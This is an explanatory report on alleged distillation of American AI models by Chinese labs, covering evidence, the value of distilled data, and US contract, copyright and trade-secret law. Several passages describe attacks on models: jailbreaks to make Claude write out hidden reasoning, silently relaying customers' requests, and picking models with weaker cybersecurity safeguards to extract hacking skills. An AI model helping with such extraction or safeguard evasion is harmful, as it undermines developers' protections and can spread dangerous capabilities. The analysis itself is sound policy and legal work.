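Anthropic also described a new method in which Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded some of their own customers' requests silently to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and kept some of the exchanges as training data. Moonshot allegedly relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period. Anthropic says MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reseller that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, apparently to collect what its customers sent and received.

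Much of this activity was aimed at hidden reasoning, the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem before it answers. Developers often show customers only a summary of this text, because the full version is unusually good training material. The accused companies allegedly found ways to make Claude write out the full version. According to Lin, OpenAI had also said by late 2026 that it had disrupted an effort to extract protected reasoning, and had linked part of that effort to people associated with Moonshot.

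### What evidence is public

The companies and agencies have published totals, model names and descriptions of methods, but outsiders cannot check the totals against the request logs, which the developers hold.

Anthropic has explained the most about how it identified its suspects. In February it cited matching internet addresses, shared payment methods, information from other companies and metadata attached to the requests. The metadata led to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic also compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. These details would be hard to explain as ordinary customer use, but they come from a competitor that used the same announcement to argue for restricting chip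 sales to China.

The public evidence that Moonshot used Fable 5 in particular is much weaker. Kratsios did not explain how the government knew. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, mocked the claim by noting that Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July. Anthropic had announced Fable in June, so Moonshot may have had a few more weeks than Xian suggested. Moonshot also would not have needed to train all of K3 in that time, only to add some of Fable's answers near the end of training.

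Even so, a few weeks is little time for Fable 5 to have influenced K3. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert concluded in August that it probably did not, because training on a teacher's answers comes at the start of a long process of further training and refinement. Anthropic's September account of Moonshot supports this, since Anthropic says that most of the requests Moonshot relayed went to Claude Opus, an older line of models, and does not mention Fable. Anthropic therefore gives good reason to think that Moonshot trained on Claude, but little evidence that Fable 5 helped produce K3.

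The allegations against DeepSeek have a similar problem with dates. The agencies linked the campaign to V3, first released in December 2024, and R1, first released in January 2025. But most of the American models they listed, including Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 and GPT-5, came out later and could have contributed only to updated versions. The agencies also called DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading, saying it leaves out the cost of distilled data. Of the models SecureWorld lists, only the GPT-4 variants are old enough to have supplied data for that training.

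Outsiders can look for traces of distillation in the finished models. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* reports that Kimi K3, asked about its identity without any other instructions, called itself Claude in 4 of 10 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 69%. In a parallel study, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt found that the result depended heavily on the wording of the question, with most Claude answers coming from one phrasing. The OpenAI and Alibaba models he tested never called themselves Claude in 48 attempts each.

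When a model calls itself by another model's name, that suggests distillation but doesn't prove it. *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* reports that a version of Olmo 3 identified itself as GPT 70.5% of the time after fine-tuning on GPT-4o's answers, but also did so 45.5% of the time after fine-tuning on answers written by people. Using GPT-4o's answers therefore raised the rate by 25 points. The effect was stronger in models with more recent training data, perhaps because that data contained more text by or about GPT from the web. The name also doesn't show how much skill the model gained from the other one.

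### How much distillation contributes

Anthropic claims that Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The three agencies go further and call distillation the core of the companies' strategy. Lambert, who uses synthetic data from other models in his own work, thinks the benefits and limits of distillation are both real.

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published the day after Anthropic's February announcement, he worked through the numbers. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. For Moonshot and MiniMax, he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives

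$$16.4\text{ million} \times 10{,}000 \approx 164\text{ billion} \quad\text{to}\quad 16.4\text{ million} \times 25{,}000 \approx 410\text{ billion}$$

tokens. That is roughly 8 to 20 times the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, and Lambert thought it could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. He still did not consider it crucial. Researchers often find that a stronger teacher makes a student worse, and working out which answers help is a research problem in itself. Reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of a leading model's performance, also requires the model to learn from its own attempts, so another model's answers cannot replace that work.

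In his August essay, he argues that distillation helps most at the beginning of post-training, when a developer wants to introduce a new way of reasoning or enter a subject where American models are far ahead. This takes about a million prompts with good answers, and most of the work remains after that. He expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning grows. Fully open projects have also found that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, so a Chinese laboratory that lost access to Claude might do nearly as well with an open model.

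Anthropic's September figures came after both essays and are far larger. By Lambert's assumptions, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would amount to between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens. His February judgement that one company's use was negligible would not apply to that volume, or to DeepSeek's later 12.1 million exchanges. But the total overstates the amount of training data, since Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems, and most of the exchanges Anthropic attributed to Zhipu were for cleaning data it had already collected. If a million good examples are enough to start post-training, further examples may also add progressively less.

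Others share his doubts. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, calls frontier outputs a "relatively sample efficient" way to get a model started on reasoning, but does not think losing them would greatly hamper Chinese laboratories. Kevin Xu, an investor who writes about Chinese technology, expects a temporary setback that would hurt independent laboratories more than large technology companies with their own data (Interconnected, *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by Lin, thinks blocking distillation would slow updates to existing models fairly soon, while limits on computing power would do more to delay the next generation.

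Part of the disagreement is about what to compare. A good experiment would take one partly trained model and finish its training twice, once with the protected model's answers and once with the best substitute the laboratory could obtain without them. If $m_0$ is the model's score before this training, $m_T$ its score with the protected teacher and $m_A$ its score with the substitute, then

$$\text{share of the gain due to the teacher} = \frac{m_T - m_A}{m_T - m_0}$$

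Suppose the model goes from 30 to 70 with the protected teacher. If it would have reached 62 with answers from an open model, the protected teacher accounts for 8 of the 40 points, or 20%. If it would have reached only 50 without any such data, the share is 50%. Someone asking whether distillation helped could fairly cite the 50% figure, but a government deciding whether to cut it off needs the 20% figure.

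Only the accused companies could run this test on their own models. An outside team could approximate it with a fully open training recipe such as Olmo's, if the teacher model's developer allowed it. Anthropic says its own research found that distillation gives "significant uplift" in the targeted skills with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but its report omits the scores and the basis for comparison.

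The effect of ending access is hard to isolate when other things change at the same time. Zhipu's GLM-5.5 model was due in November 2026 and was late. American developers were disrupting distillation when a US rule limiting Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres took effect on 19 November, and the sources Lin cites blame the rule for possible further delay. The release date will therefore be weak evidence about distillation.

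### Commercial harm and safety harm

Most of the accusations describe commercial harm. Wildeford argues in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* that a company that spends billions on training has to recover the money from customers, while a rival that saves on development can charge less or give its model away. This harm depends on how much skill the rival gained and whether it took customers, and it is the same whether or not the rival's model is safe. Google's complaint concerns only this kind of harm. Kratsios's July accusation is about stolen technology, and in the advisory the agencies listed skills such as coding, customer service and legal work and warned of a threat to "U.S. technological leadership".

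Even the jailbreaks in these campaigns are mostly commercial. Hiding a model's reasoning protects its developer's investment but does not stop the model from helping with a weapon. Someone who gets around that measure breaks the developer's rules but does not defeat a public safety safeguard.

OpenAI warned in its February letter that copied models may lack guardrails and give dangerous answers in high-risk fields. The White House memorandum in April and Anthropic's announcements made similar claims. Whether a distilled model loses safeguards depends largely on its later training. The companies have not published tests showing that any of the accused models is less safe than it would have been without distillation.

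Zhipu's alleged campaign has the clearest connection to safety. Anthropic says that before Zhipu released GLM 5.3, its researchers set out to copy the hacking skills of leading American models, using puzzles built from public records of software flaws. They tried Fable first but gave up on it because its cybersecurity safeguards made the results worse. They then turned to another American company's best model, which Anthropic does not name, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers. According to Anthropic, they chose these two models because they thought the safeguards were weaker.

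If this account is right, safeguards can protect against distillation as well as direct misuse, but a single competitor with weaker safeguards undoes much of the benefit. The campaign also matters for safety even if Zhipu only wanted a better product. Hacking skill is useful to defenders, but the campaign could make it available in a model with fewer restrictions.

Anthropic makes a broader claim that would make ordinary distillation a safety concern too. It reports that a model distilled from a frontier model can help with dangerous biological or cybersecurity work even when the collected exchanges contain little about either subject, because better general reasoning improves almost everything. This goes further than the elicitation result, where the gain fell sharply as the training subject moved away from the target. General reasoning might carry over to other subjects more than technical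 knowledge does, but this is hard to judge without Anthropic's data.

The relayed requests harmed customers of Moonshot and DeepSeek. Anthropic found names, company documents and live passwords in conversations that people thought they were having with a Chinese model. Relaying could also mislead anyone who bought or published such conversations as Kimi or DeepSeek outputs, since some would be Claude's.

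Distillation can do the most harm to safety in cases the accusations don't cover. Someone who collects a few thousand chemistry answers under their own name and fine-tunes an open model at home is not running an industrial-scale campaign, so they fall outside Anthropic's definition of illicit distillation. Under the test of consent, they are doing adversarial distillation if the developer objects to that use of its outputs. The same applies to a university researcher who repeats the experiment to publish a warning. Developers state such objections in advance mainly through their terms of service.

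## What the terms of service forbid, and whom they bind

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) give ChatGPT users ownership of its answers but forbid using them to "develop models that compete with OpenAI". Most large developers impose a similar ban to protect their business, and they also ban certain harmful uses to protect other people. Whether an elicitation attack breaks these rules depends on whose model the attacker used and what the attacker meant to do with the result.

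### What the contracts forbid

OpenAI transfers to the user whatever rights it has in an answer, "if any". It adds those words because American law probably gives nobody a copyright in text without a human author. Anthropic makes a similar transfer to its business customers, according to *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, a page on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. The clause it quotes makes the transfer conditional on the customer complying with the contract. A customer who trains a rival model on Claude's answers might therefore never acquire Anthropic's rights in them, though the customer would lose nothing if Anthropic had no rights to transfer.

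Since the user owns the answers, a ban on training with them has to work as a promise by the user. Companies word that promise quite differently. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientist Henderson and the Stanford law professor Lemley, collects clauses from eight companies. Some of them appear in the table alongside newer terms. The table's entry for Anthropic's usage policy relies on the summary in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, which gives the policy's effective date as 12 November 2026.

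| Terms | Date | Training on outputs that the company forbids | Only competing models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumer terms | January 2026 | Developing models that compete with OpenAI | Yes |
| OpenAI, business agreement | May 2025 | The same, with two exceptions | Yes |
| Anthropic, commercial terms | June 2025 | Building a competing product or service, including training competing models | Yes |
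| Anthropic, usage policy | November 2026 | Training other AI models without Anthropic's permission | No |
| Google, Gemini API terms | February 2025 | Developing models that compete with the services | Yes |
| Microsoft, services agreement | July 2024 | Creating, training or improving any other AI service | No |
| Meta, Llama 2 licence | July 2023 | Improving any other large language model | No |
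| Meta, Llama 3.1 licence | July 2024 | None, but the names of derived models must begin with "Llama" | Not applicable |

Some of these clauses may have changed since. For example, a new version of OpenAI's business agreement took effect in January 2026 (ConductAtlas, 2026). The customer still owned all output in August, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*.

The bans on harm are more alike. In the versions that Henderson and Lemley quote, from 2023 to early 2025, OpenAI forbids customers to develop or use weapons, Anthropic forbids them to help make or trade illegal weapons, Google forbids dangerous or illegal activities, and Meta forbids violence and terrorism. According to its *Usage Policy Update*, Anthropic later added a section on malicious hacking but still allows people to look for flaws in a system with its owner's consent.

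These lists also cover much smaller wrongs, such as academic cheating and giving professional advice without a qualified person's review. Developers' safeguards don't enforce all of these rules, so a customer can break the terms without receiving a refusal. Henderson and Lemley found that models would readily give medical, financial and legal advice that the terms restricted.

### Which ban reaches which case

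The table applies the bans to the four hypothetical cases, assuming that a court would enforce the contract as written.

| Case | OpenAI's ban on competing models | Anthropic's ban on unapproved training | Bans on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival developer | Breach | Breach | No breach |
| Malicious individual | Probably no breach | Breach | Breach |
| Person who downloads a dataset | Not bound | Not bound | Not bound |
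| University researcher | Probably no breach | Breach | Probably no breach |

The malicious individual breaches the bans on harm even though every question was harmless. OpenAI's consumer terms forbid using the service for any "illegal, harmful, or abusive activity", which includes collecting training data for a chemical weapons assistant. The ban depends on the customer's purpose, but the company and its classifiers have access only to the questions.

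The terms are less clear when that purpose is absent. Suppose a hobbyist fine-tunes an open model on a few thousand of OpenAI's chemistry answers and keeps it at home to help with coursework. The model has no customers, so on an ordinary reading it does not compete with OpenAI.

OpenAI's business agreement gives some reason to doubt this reading. It allows customers to use outputs to train models that classify or organise data, as long as they don't distribute those models. The drafters would hardly have needed that condition if a model that never leaves its owner's premises could not compete with OpenAI. OpenAI could argue that a private chat model competes because its owner no longer has to buy answers from OpenAI. A court might find that argument strained for the hobbyist but more convincing for a company that replaced a large subscription.

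The same agreement also forbids "model extraction or stealing attacks", whether or not the result competes, but doesn't define them. Fine-tuning on a few thousand answers from one branch of chemistry copies a narrow skill and reveals nothing about how OpenAI built its model. Henderson and Lemley think it is unclear whether training on outputs counts as reverse engineering in the usual sense.

OpenAI's consumer terms also ban automatic extraction of outputs, so using a script to collect 5,000 answers from ChatGPT breaks them, but typing the 5,000 questions by hand does not. Business customers use a programming interface built for automated requests, and their agreement forbids only extraction that the service doesn't permit. Both contracts also forbid bypassing safety measures, which a jailbreak clearly does but an elicitation attack doesn't need to do.

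Most of these questions don't arise under Anthropic's usage policy. Anyone who trains another model on Claude's answers without permission is in breach, whether they are a terrorist, a rival, a safety researcher or a hobbyist. This makes a breach far easier to show, but it also forbids much harmless activity. An earlier, May 2024 version of Anthropic's consumer terms was less clear. It banned developing competing products, "including to develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models", which could mean that all training counts as competition or that only training a competing model does.

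The university researcher doesn't intend to sell the model or hurt anyone, but would still need Anthropic's permission. Under OpenAI's terms, the main risk is that OpenAI treats building a dangerous model as a harmful activity, even when the purpose is to measure the danger.

### Henderson and Lemley's case against enforcement

Henderson and Lemley argue that developers should not count on any of these clauses in court, and that the ban on competing models is the weakest. They first reason that a developer probably has no copyright in its model's outputs and has usually given the user any rights it did have. The developer therefore cannot sue a distiller for infringing copyright in those outputs and has to rely on contract.

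A contract claim requires a contract, and Henderson and Lemley accept that one is easy to establish. Most American courts hold users to a website's terms if the site gave them reasonable notice. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, enforces terms that a user has clicked to accept, but not terms that merely appear somewhere on a site. It treats notices beside a sign-in button as falling in between. Anthropic requires people to accept its terms when they create an account, so a registered customer would struggle to deny having agreed.

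A court may refuse to enforce a clause in a valid contract. American law generally lets a company refuse to deal with a rival, but courts are more suspicious when the company agrees to deal only if the rival promises not to compete. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), an appeals court refused to let a software company enforce its copyright because its licence barred customers from making competing software for 99 years. In 2024 a California court allowed a case to proceed that accused LinkedIn of giving better data access to companies that had promised not to compete with it.

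This part of the argument seems weaker for distillation than for other kinds of competition, because a ban on training a rival model with a company's outputs leaves the customer free to build one by other means. *Lasercomb* also concerned copyright misuse, and a developer relying only on contract does not assert a copyright. But Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use its services to build any competing product, so a software company that used Claude to write code for its own chatbot could breach them without training anything on Claude's answers.

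### Copyright preemption

The most serious obstacle is preemption, the rule that federal copyright law displaces state law on the same ground. Contract law in the US is state law. According to a 2023 article by the law firm Perkins Coie, *Does Copyright Law Preempt Contractual Provisions Imposing AI-Related Usage Restrictions on Content?*, courts usually ask whether the material is of a kind that copyright law covers, and whether the right the plaintiff claims is equivalent to one that copyright gives its owners, such as the right to control copying. If the answer to both is yes, the claim fails.

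Courts disagree about whether a contractual promise can ever be equivalent to a copyright. The table lists the outcomes of the main cases.

| Case and court | What the contract forbade | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, Seventh Circuit, 1996 | Commercial use of a telephone directory database | Contract claim survived |
| *Universal Instruments v. Micro Systems*, Second Circuit, 2019 | Modifying source code beyond the limits of a licence | Contract claim failed |
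| *ML Genius v. Google*, Second Circuit, 2022 | Copying material from a song lyrics website | Contract claim failed |
| *X Corp. v. Bright Data*, federal trial court in California, 2024 | Scraping public posts from a social network | Contract claim failed |

In *ProCD*, a customer bought a database of telephone listings and used its contents in a commercial product, although the licence inside the box forbade this. The court held that contract rights are not equivalent to copyright, because a contract restricts only the people who made it, whereas a copyright restricts everyone. On this reasoning, copyright law almost never displaces a contract. Perkins Coie described this as the dominant approach among federal appeals courts.

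The Second Circuit, which covers New York, looks instead at what the contract claim would protect. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions through an intermediary and showing them in search results. Genius could not sue for copyright infringement because it did not own the lyrics, so it relied on its terms of service. The court held that Genius was trying to control copying and derivative use, which copyright law already governs. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

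*X Corp. v. Bright Data* reached a similar result on different grounds. Bright Data had collected public posts from X, formerly Twitter, and sold them. Judge Alsup asked whether enforcing X's terms would obstruct the purposes of copyright law, even if X's rights were not strictly equivalent to a copyright. He found that it would, for three reasons. X held only a non-exclusive licence to its users' posts but wanted to exclude others from them. Its terms would have removed the defence of fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. They would also have restricted material that Congress left free for everyone, such as user names and counts of likes. He concluded that X was trying to create a "private copyright system".

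Henderson and Lemley think the ban on competing models has all three faults: it gives a developer control over text in which it holds no copyright, restricts users who have been promised ownership of that text, and denies distillers the fair use defence that developers rely on when they train on other people's writing. They call *Genius* "almost exactly the same scenario" as distillation, since Genius also used a contract to control copying of material it did not own.

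### The case for enforcement

The comparison with *Genius* is inexact. Google showed its users the text Genius had transcribed. A distiller copies answers into a dataset to train a model with the teacher's skill, and that model may never repeat any of them. A developer could argue that its ban concerns what the customer builds and that the copying is incidental. Henderson and Lemley themselves think a ban on a particular use is more likely to survive than a ban on copying.

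*ProCD* may be the closer precedent. Like an AI developer, ProCD was using a contract to protect material with little or no copyright protection, because the Supreme Court had held in 1991 that an ordinary telephone directory was not original enough for copyright. ProCD could still enforce its terms against a customer who used the material commercially.

Judge Alsup's reasoning also leaves developers some room to enforce their terms. X's terms covered posts that anyone could read. In a separate case, Meta failed to show that Bright Data had breached its terms, because Bright Data could collect public posts without logging in. A model's answer doesn't exist until a customer asks for it, and most customers have accepted the terms by then. Judge Alsup also distinguished X's standard terms from a contract negotiated between two sophisticated companies, so a large customer that had negotiated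 its agreement with OpenAI would find it harder to rely on his decision.

Courts have displaced contract and other state-law claims over uncopyrightable facts and ideas because Congress meant to leave those free. But text without a human author lacks protection for a different reason, so developers could also argue that model outputs fall entirely outside the kind of material copyright law governs. Henderson and Lemley cite a 2004 appeals court decision, *Dunlap v. G&L*, that refused on similar grounds to displace a claim over ideas. They hope other courts will ignore it, and it conflicts with most of the cases they discuss, but those cases were about things people had made.

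Much would depend on where the developer sued. OpenAI's terms for American customers choose California law and the courts of San Francisco, which brings in the Ninth Circuit. Henderson and Lemley cite a 2017 survey that placed the Ninth Circuit among the courts that follow *ProCD*, but they believe it may since have moved away. Perkins Coie suggested that AI companies reconsider their choice of law and court for this reason. Judge Alsup decided the X case in the same California courts, but his decision does not bind other judges.

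OpenAI's business customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK contract under Irish law. For consumers there, OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* apply the law of the country where they live. US federal preemption displaces state law, so it should have no direct effect on these contracts, though local consumer protection law might affect them.

Henderson and Lemley's strongest point is that enforcing the ban may be unfair, since developers may themselves have broken websites' terms when they collected training data. A judge may well dislike that, but in a court that follows *ProCD*, a customer who clicked to accept a promise probably still has to keep it. Aishwarya Tiwari, a law student writing in November 2026 for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, also thinks a developer has a viable claim against a direct customer who breaks the ban, and calls contract the most direct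 tool now available.

### Why bans on harm are easier to defend

The preemption argument is weaker against a ban on harmful uses. Many courts ask whether a claim requires proof of something that a copyright claim does not, and whether that makes it a different kind of claim. Copying an answer is enough for a copyright claim, but breaching a ban on building weapons also requires a dangerous purpose, which is unrelated to who may copy the text.

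Henderson and Lemley give the example of a group that runs a disinformation campaign by copying ChatGPT's answers onto social media. OpenAI doesn't own the text, and the group mostly copies and displays it. But OpenAI could argue that its complaint is about the deception and the damage to its own reputation. Henderson and Lemley compare this with *Downing v. Abercrombie & Fitch* (2001), in which surfers could sue a clothing company that put their photograph in an advertising campaign, identified them by name and sold copies of their shirts. The Ninth Circuit later explained that the company had gone well beyond republishing the photograph.

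A court can still reject a harm clause that in effect protects copyright. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, once threatened in its terms to recover money from users who infringed others' intellectual property. Henderson and Lemley think a court would probably treat that as an attempt to enforce someone else's copyright. They also warn that if other courts adopt Judge Alsup's approach, even bans that are really meant to prevent harm could face a challenge. Alsup did accept, however, that copyright law should not displace state privacy laws.

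The legal position of the malicious individual is therefore the clearest of the four cases, but a lawsuit would achieve little. The threat of one is unlikely to deter someone willing to commit mass murder. The developer would also need evidence of what the customer planned, and by the time it had any, the trained model might be on a private machine. A contract claim would compensate the developer only for its own losses, and its only loss might be embarrassment. People hurt by the weapon could not sue under OpenAI's business agreement, because it gives no rights to third parties.

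The damages may be small even in a commercial case. OpenAI's business agreement lets it claim lost profits when a customer breaks the restrictions on use, but caps the customer's total liability at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. Deliberate distillation might count as wilful misconduct, which the cap doesn't cover, so the two sides would probably argue about what the customer knew.

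### People who never agreed

A contract normally binds only the parties to it, a rule that lawyers call privity. A developer therefore has a hard time enforcing its terms against someone who downloads a dataset, because that person promised the developer nothing and the stranger who posted the dataset could not make a promise on their behalf. Courts have sometimes enforced restrictions against the next owner of an object or a copy of a program, but Henderson and Lemley point out that AI companies attach no such terms to their outputs and probably have no property rights in them to which a restriction could attach.

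OpenAI's wording widens this gap. Its business agreement bans certain uses of "Output", which it defines as what the service returns in response to the customer's own input. Answers generated for other users don't count as the customer's. The consumer terms define the word similarly. So even a downloader who has accepted OpenAI's terms probably doesn't break the ban by training a competing model on answers that a stranger collected.

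Privity also limits a developer's argument against preemption. The developer's best authority is *ProCD*, where the court enforced the contract because it bound only the people who had agreed to it. If a developer claimed that its terms bound everyone who later obtained its outputs, it would be claiming something much more like a copyright, and a court would have a better reason to find the terms preempted.

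Developers have responded by making their direct customers responsible for what others do. OpenAI's business customers may not resell access to their accounts or trade in API keys, the codes that identify a customer to the service, and they are responsible for everyone who uses the model through their products. The Anthropic clause that ConductAtlas quotes forbids customers to resell without approval or to "support any third party's attempt" to build a competing product or copy the service.

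That last clause addresses one of Henderson and Lemley's objections. They argued that a customer who asked a model a series of questions for a rival would probably break no rule, because companies generally don't restrict sharing outputs. Under Anthropic's terms, a customer who knew what the rival wanted would be in breach, but the rival would not be unless it had also agreed to the terms.

The alleged Chinese campaigns show how this works with intermediaries:

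- Someone who opens a fraudulent account accepts the terms, so a false name does not remove the breach. It only makes it harder to prove who committed it.
- A proxy service that resells access breaks the terms of every account it uses. Whether its customers are also bound depends on whether they saw the terms, and a proxy has little reason to show them.
- The original users owned the answers in the Claude transcripts that SenseTime allegedly bought. If they shared them without knowing that someone would train on them, there may be no breach by anyone in the chain apart from a vendor that had accepted Anthropic's terms and knew the purpose.
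- The Moonshot customers who allegedly received Claude's answers had no dealings with Anthropic, so one who later trained a model on those answers would owe Anthropic nothing under its terms.

Tiwari concludes that a competitor who sends its requests through intermediaries, or buys outputs from a data broker, may breach no contract. A developer might try to sue such a competitor for inducing someone else to break a contract. X made such a claim against Bright Data, but Judge Alsup held that copyright law displaced the state-law claims based on scraping and selling data.

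### How developers have enforced their terms

When Henderson and Lemley published their article in 2025, no AI developer had sued for damages or an injunction over these terms. Developers had enforced them by closing accounts or threatening to. In January 2024, OpenAI banned the developer of a chatbot that imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips, built for a group that supported him. That September, it warned users who tried to expose its new reasoning model's hidden reasoning that they could lose access. In August 2025, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms.

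A developer can close an account for violating a clause in its terms without a court first ruling that the clause is valid. Judge Alsup's decision stopped X from suing over scraped posts, but it gave nobody a right to an account with X. Even if a court declined to award damages for training a competing model, the developer could usually still refuse to serve the customer who trained it.

The contracts also let developers look for breaches. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, customers of certain models agree that Anthropic may keep their inputs and outputs and review them for safety. OpenAI's business agreement allows it to keep material that breaks its restrictions after a customer has left, and to share information about that material where necessary to protect its services or other people. Sharing could allow one company to warn another about an attacker who moves between them.

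A claim for money would mostly be handled in private. OpenAI's US consumer and business terms require both sides to spend up to 60 days trying to settle and then send most disputes to private arbitration, though OpenAI can ask a court for an order to stop abuse of its services. Consumers can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening an account. The lack of a public judgment is therefore weak evidence that no developer has ever sought compensation from a customer.

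Henderson and Lemley think developers avoid the courts because a win could hurt them. Companies that gather training data from the web benefit if courts refuse to enforce bans on scraping, so a victory over a distiller could help the websites whose terms those companies may have broken. Henderson and Lemley suggest this may be why Google has not sued the companies that reportedly collected YouTube videos for training. If a developer lost, the ruling could encourage other courts to follow Judge Alsup and weaken the bans on harmful use too.

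Cost is a less convincing explanation for companies of this size. Embarrassment may be a better one, because a defendant could ask how the plaintiff had trained its own models. Elon Musk's admission in court that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's technology suggests that some American developers would find that question embarrassing. In a suit against a Chinese company, it would also be difficult to prove who was behind the accounts and then to collect any award.

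Under OpenAI's consumer terms, the company can still enforce a rule it has previously left unenforced, so a distiller can't safely treat years of tolerance as permission. A regulator could also act on a breach that the developer ignores. In February 2025 Melissa Holyoak, then a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair competition in the US, said that DeepSeek had competed unfairly by training on AI outputs in violation of OpenAI's policies.

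## Copyright, trade secrets and computer-access law

If a developer has no contract with the person who trained on its model's answers, it needs a legal claim that does not depend on one. The main candidates in American law are copyright, which prohibits unauthorized copying of protected works; trade secret law, which protects confidential business information; and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking statute. All three apply poorly to distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, when the distiller obtained the answers honestly.

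### Copyright in a model's answers

To win a copyright claim, a plaintiff must own a valid copyright and show that the defendant copied original parts of the work. A developer suing over its model's answers would struggle to show ownership. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register copyright in a picture, naming his image-making program as its sole author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that the Copyright Act requires a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision on 2 March 2026. If a model writes an answer and no person contributes to its wording, the answer has no copyright owner.

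Because Thaler had named a machine as sole author, the court did not have to decide how much a person must contribute. On that question, the US Copyright Office concluded in a January 2025 report that prompts alone generally give a user too little control over the output to make the user its author. Copyright still covers what a person adds, such as their own text that remains visible in the output, creative edits, or an original selection of several outputs.

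Some scholars would recognise human authorship more often. In a 2019 article, Jane Ginsburg and Luke Ali Budiardjo argued that the person who builds and trains a machine, or the one who requests the output, is often involved enough to count as the output's author. Variant, an investment firm that says the legality of distillation matters to its business, cites this in *License to Distill* as the best counterargument to its own view that outputs have no copyright. Even if a court agreed with the 2019 article, the developer would gain little, because its terms usually pass any rights in outputs to the customer.

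Someone who downloads a stranger's dataset faces more legal risk from people whose writing it contains than from the model's developer. The dataset may include questions the collector wrote, documents users pasted into their conversations, and passages of books the model memorised in training. Any of this text may have a human author who never agreed to its publication.

Copyright also protects the way someone expresses an idea, but not facts or methods. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, argues that a distiller copies a model's behaviour, which copyright does not protect. The malicious individual's chemistry dataset would consist largely of facts and procedures, so much of it would be free to use even if a chemist had written every word.

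Variant considers whether Anthropic could claim copyright in the model's weights or training data rather than its answers. But an automatic process sets the weights, and a distiller never sees them. Anthropic could own a copyright in the training data, as a collection of other people's work, only if it had selected or arranged the material creatively, and the answers don't reveal the selection.

A separate statute, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, prohibits breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works. In 2007 a court found that Ticketmaster would probably win a claim under the act against a company that sold bots to defeat its CAPTCHAs. An AI developer could make a similar claim against someone who evades its blocks, but it would have to identify a copyrighted work behind them, and its model's answers probably don't qualify.

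### Whether answers on sale can be secret

A trade secret is information that has economic value because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner sue someone who acquires the secret by improper means, which include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and espionage. Reverse engineering, or learning how a product works by studying it, is lawful. The owner can also sue people they have never dealt with, if those people use the secret and knew, or had reason to know, that someone else had acquired it improperly.

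Tishler (2026) writes in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* that a model's weights and private training methods easily qualify as trade secrets. It is harder to claim the model's answers as trade secrets because the developer sells them to the public. Developers' best precedent for that claim is *Compulife v. Newman*, a dispute over life insurance quotes.

Compulife's website gave free quotes calculated from an encrypted database of insurance rates. Competitors used a program to collect quotes in bulk and put them on their own sites. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Rutstein, 2024), a defendant's request for Supreme Court review, describes more than 800,000 automated requests in four days. The site did not limit requests or ask visitors to accept any terms. The trial court estimated that the competitors took between 3 million and 43.5 million quotes.

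The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, heard the case twice. In 2020 it held that the whole database could be a trade secret even though anyone could look up a single quote. It reasoned that Compulife had implicitly let the public take as many quotes as a person could collect by hand, but a robot could take far more. It compared the robot's copying with a 1970 case in which photographers flew over an unfinished DuPont plant to learn about a secret process. In 2024 the court upheld a finding that the competitors had used improper means, along with damages of about $553,000.

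Rutstein argued that collecting quotes by robot should be lawful if collecting them by hand is. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2025, according to WilmerHale's *Readily Ascertainable* (2025). Lawyers had also criticized the 2020 decision, including in IPWatchdog's *‘Improper Means’* (2020), which called its reasoning flawed.

A large distillation campaign can match the scale in *Compulife*. The competitors there sent about 2.3 requests a second, while Anthropic's figures for Alibaba work out at about 19 exchanges a second from May to July 2026. But Compulife gave only implied permission, to people browsing its website. Developers build programming interfaces for automated requests and charge by volume, so a paying customer has express permission to collect more than a person could type. Tiwari thinks the decision therefore doesn't cover such customers. She adds that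 the 2024 court also relied on the competitors having copied the order of Compulife's code, which they needed to do to collect the quotes.

A malicious individual could collect 5,000 answers without a robot by typing one question a minute for about 83 hours, and the Eleventh Circuit thought manual collection was unlikely ever to be improper.

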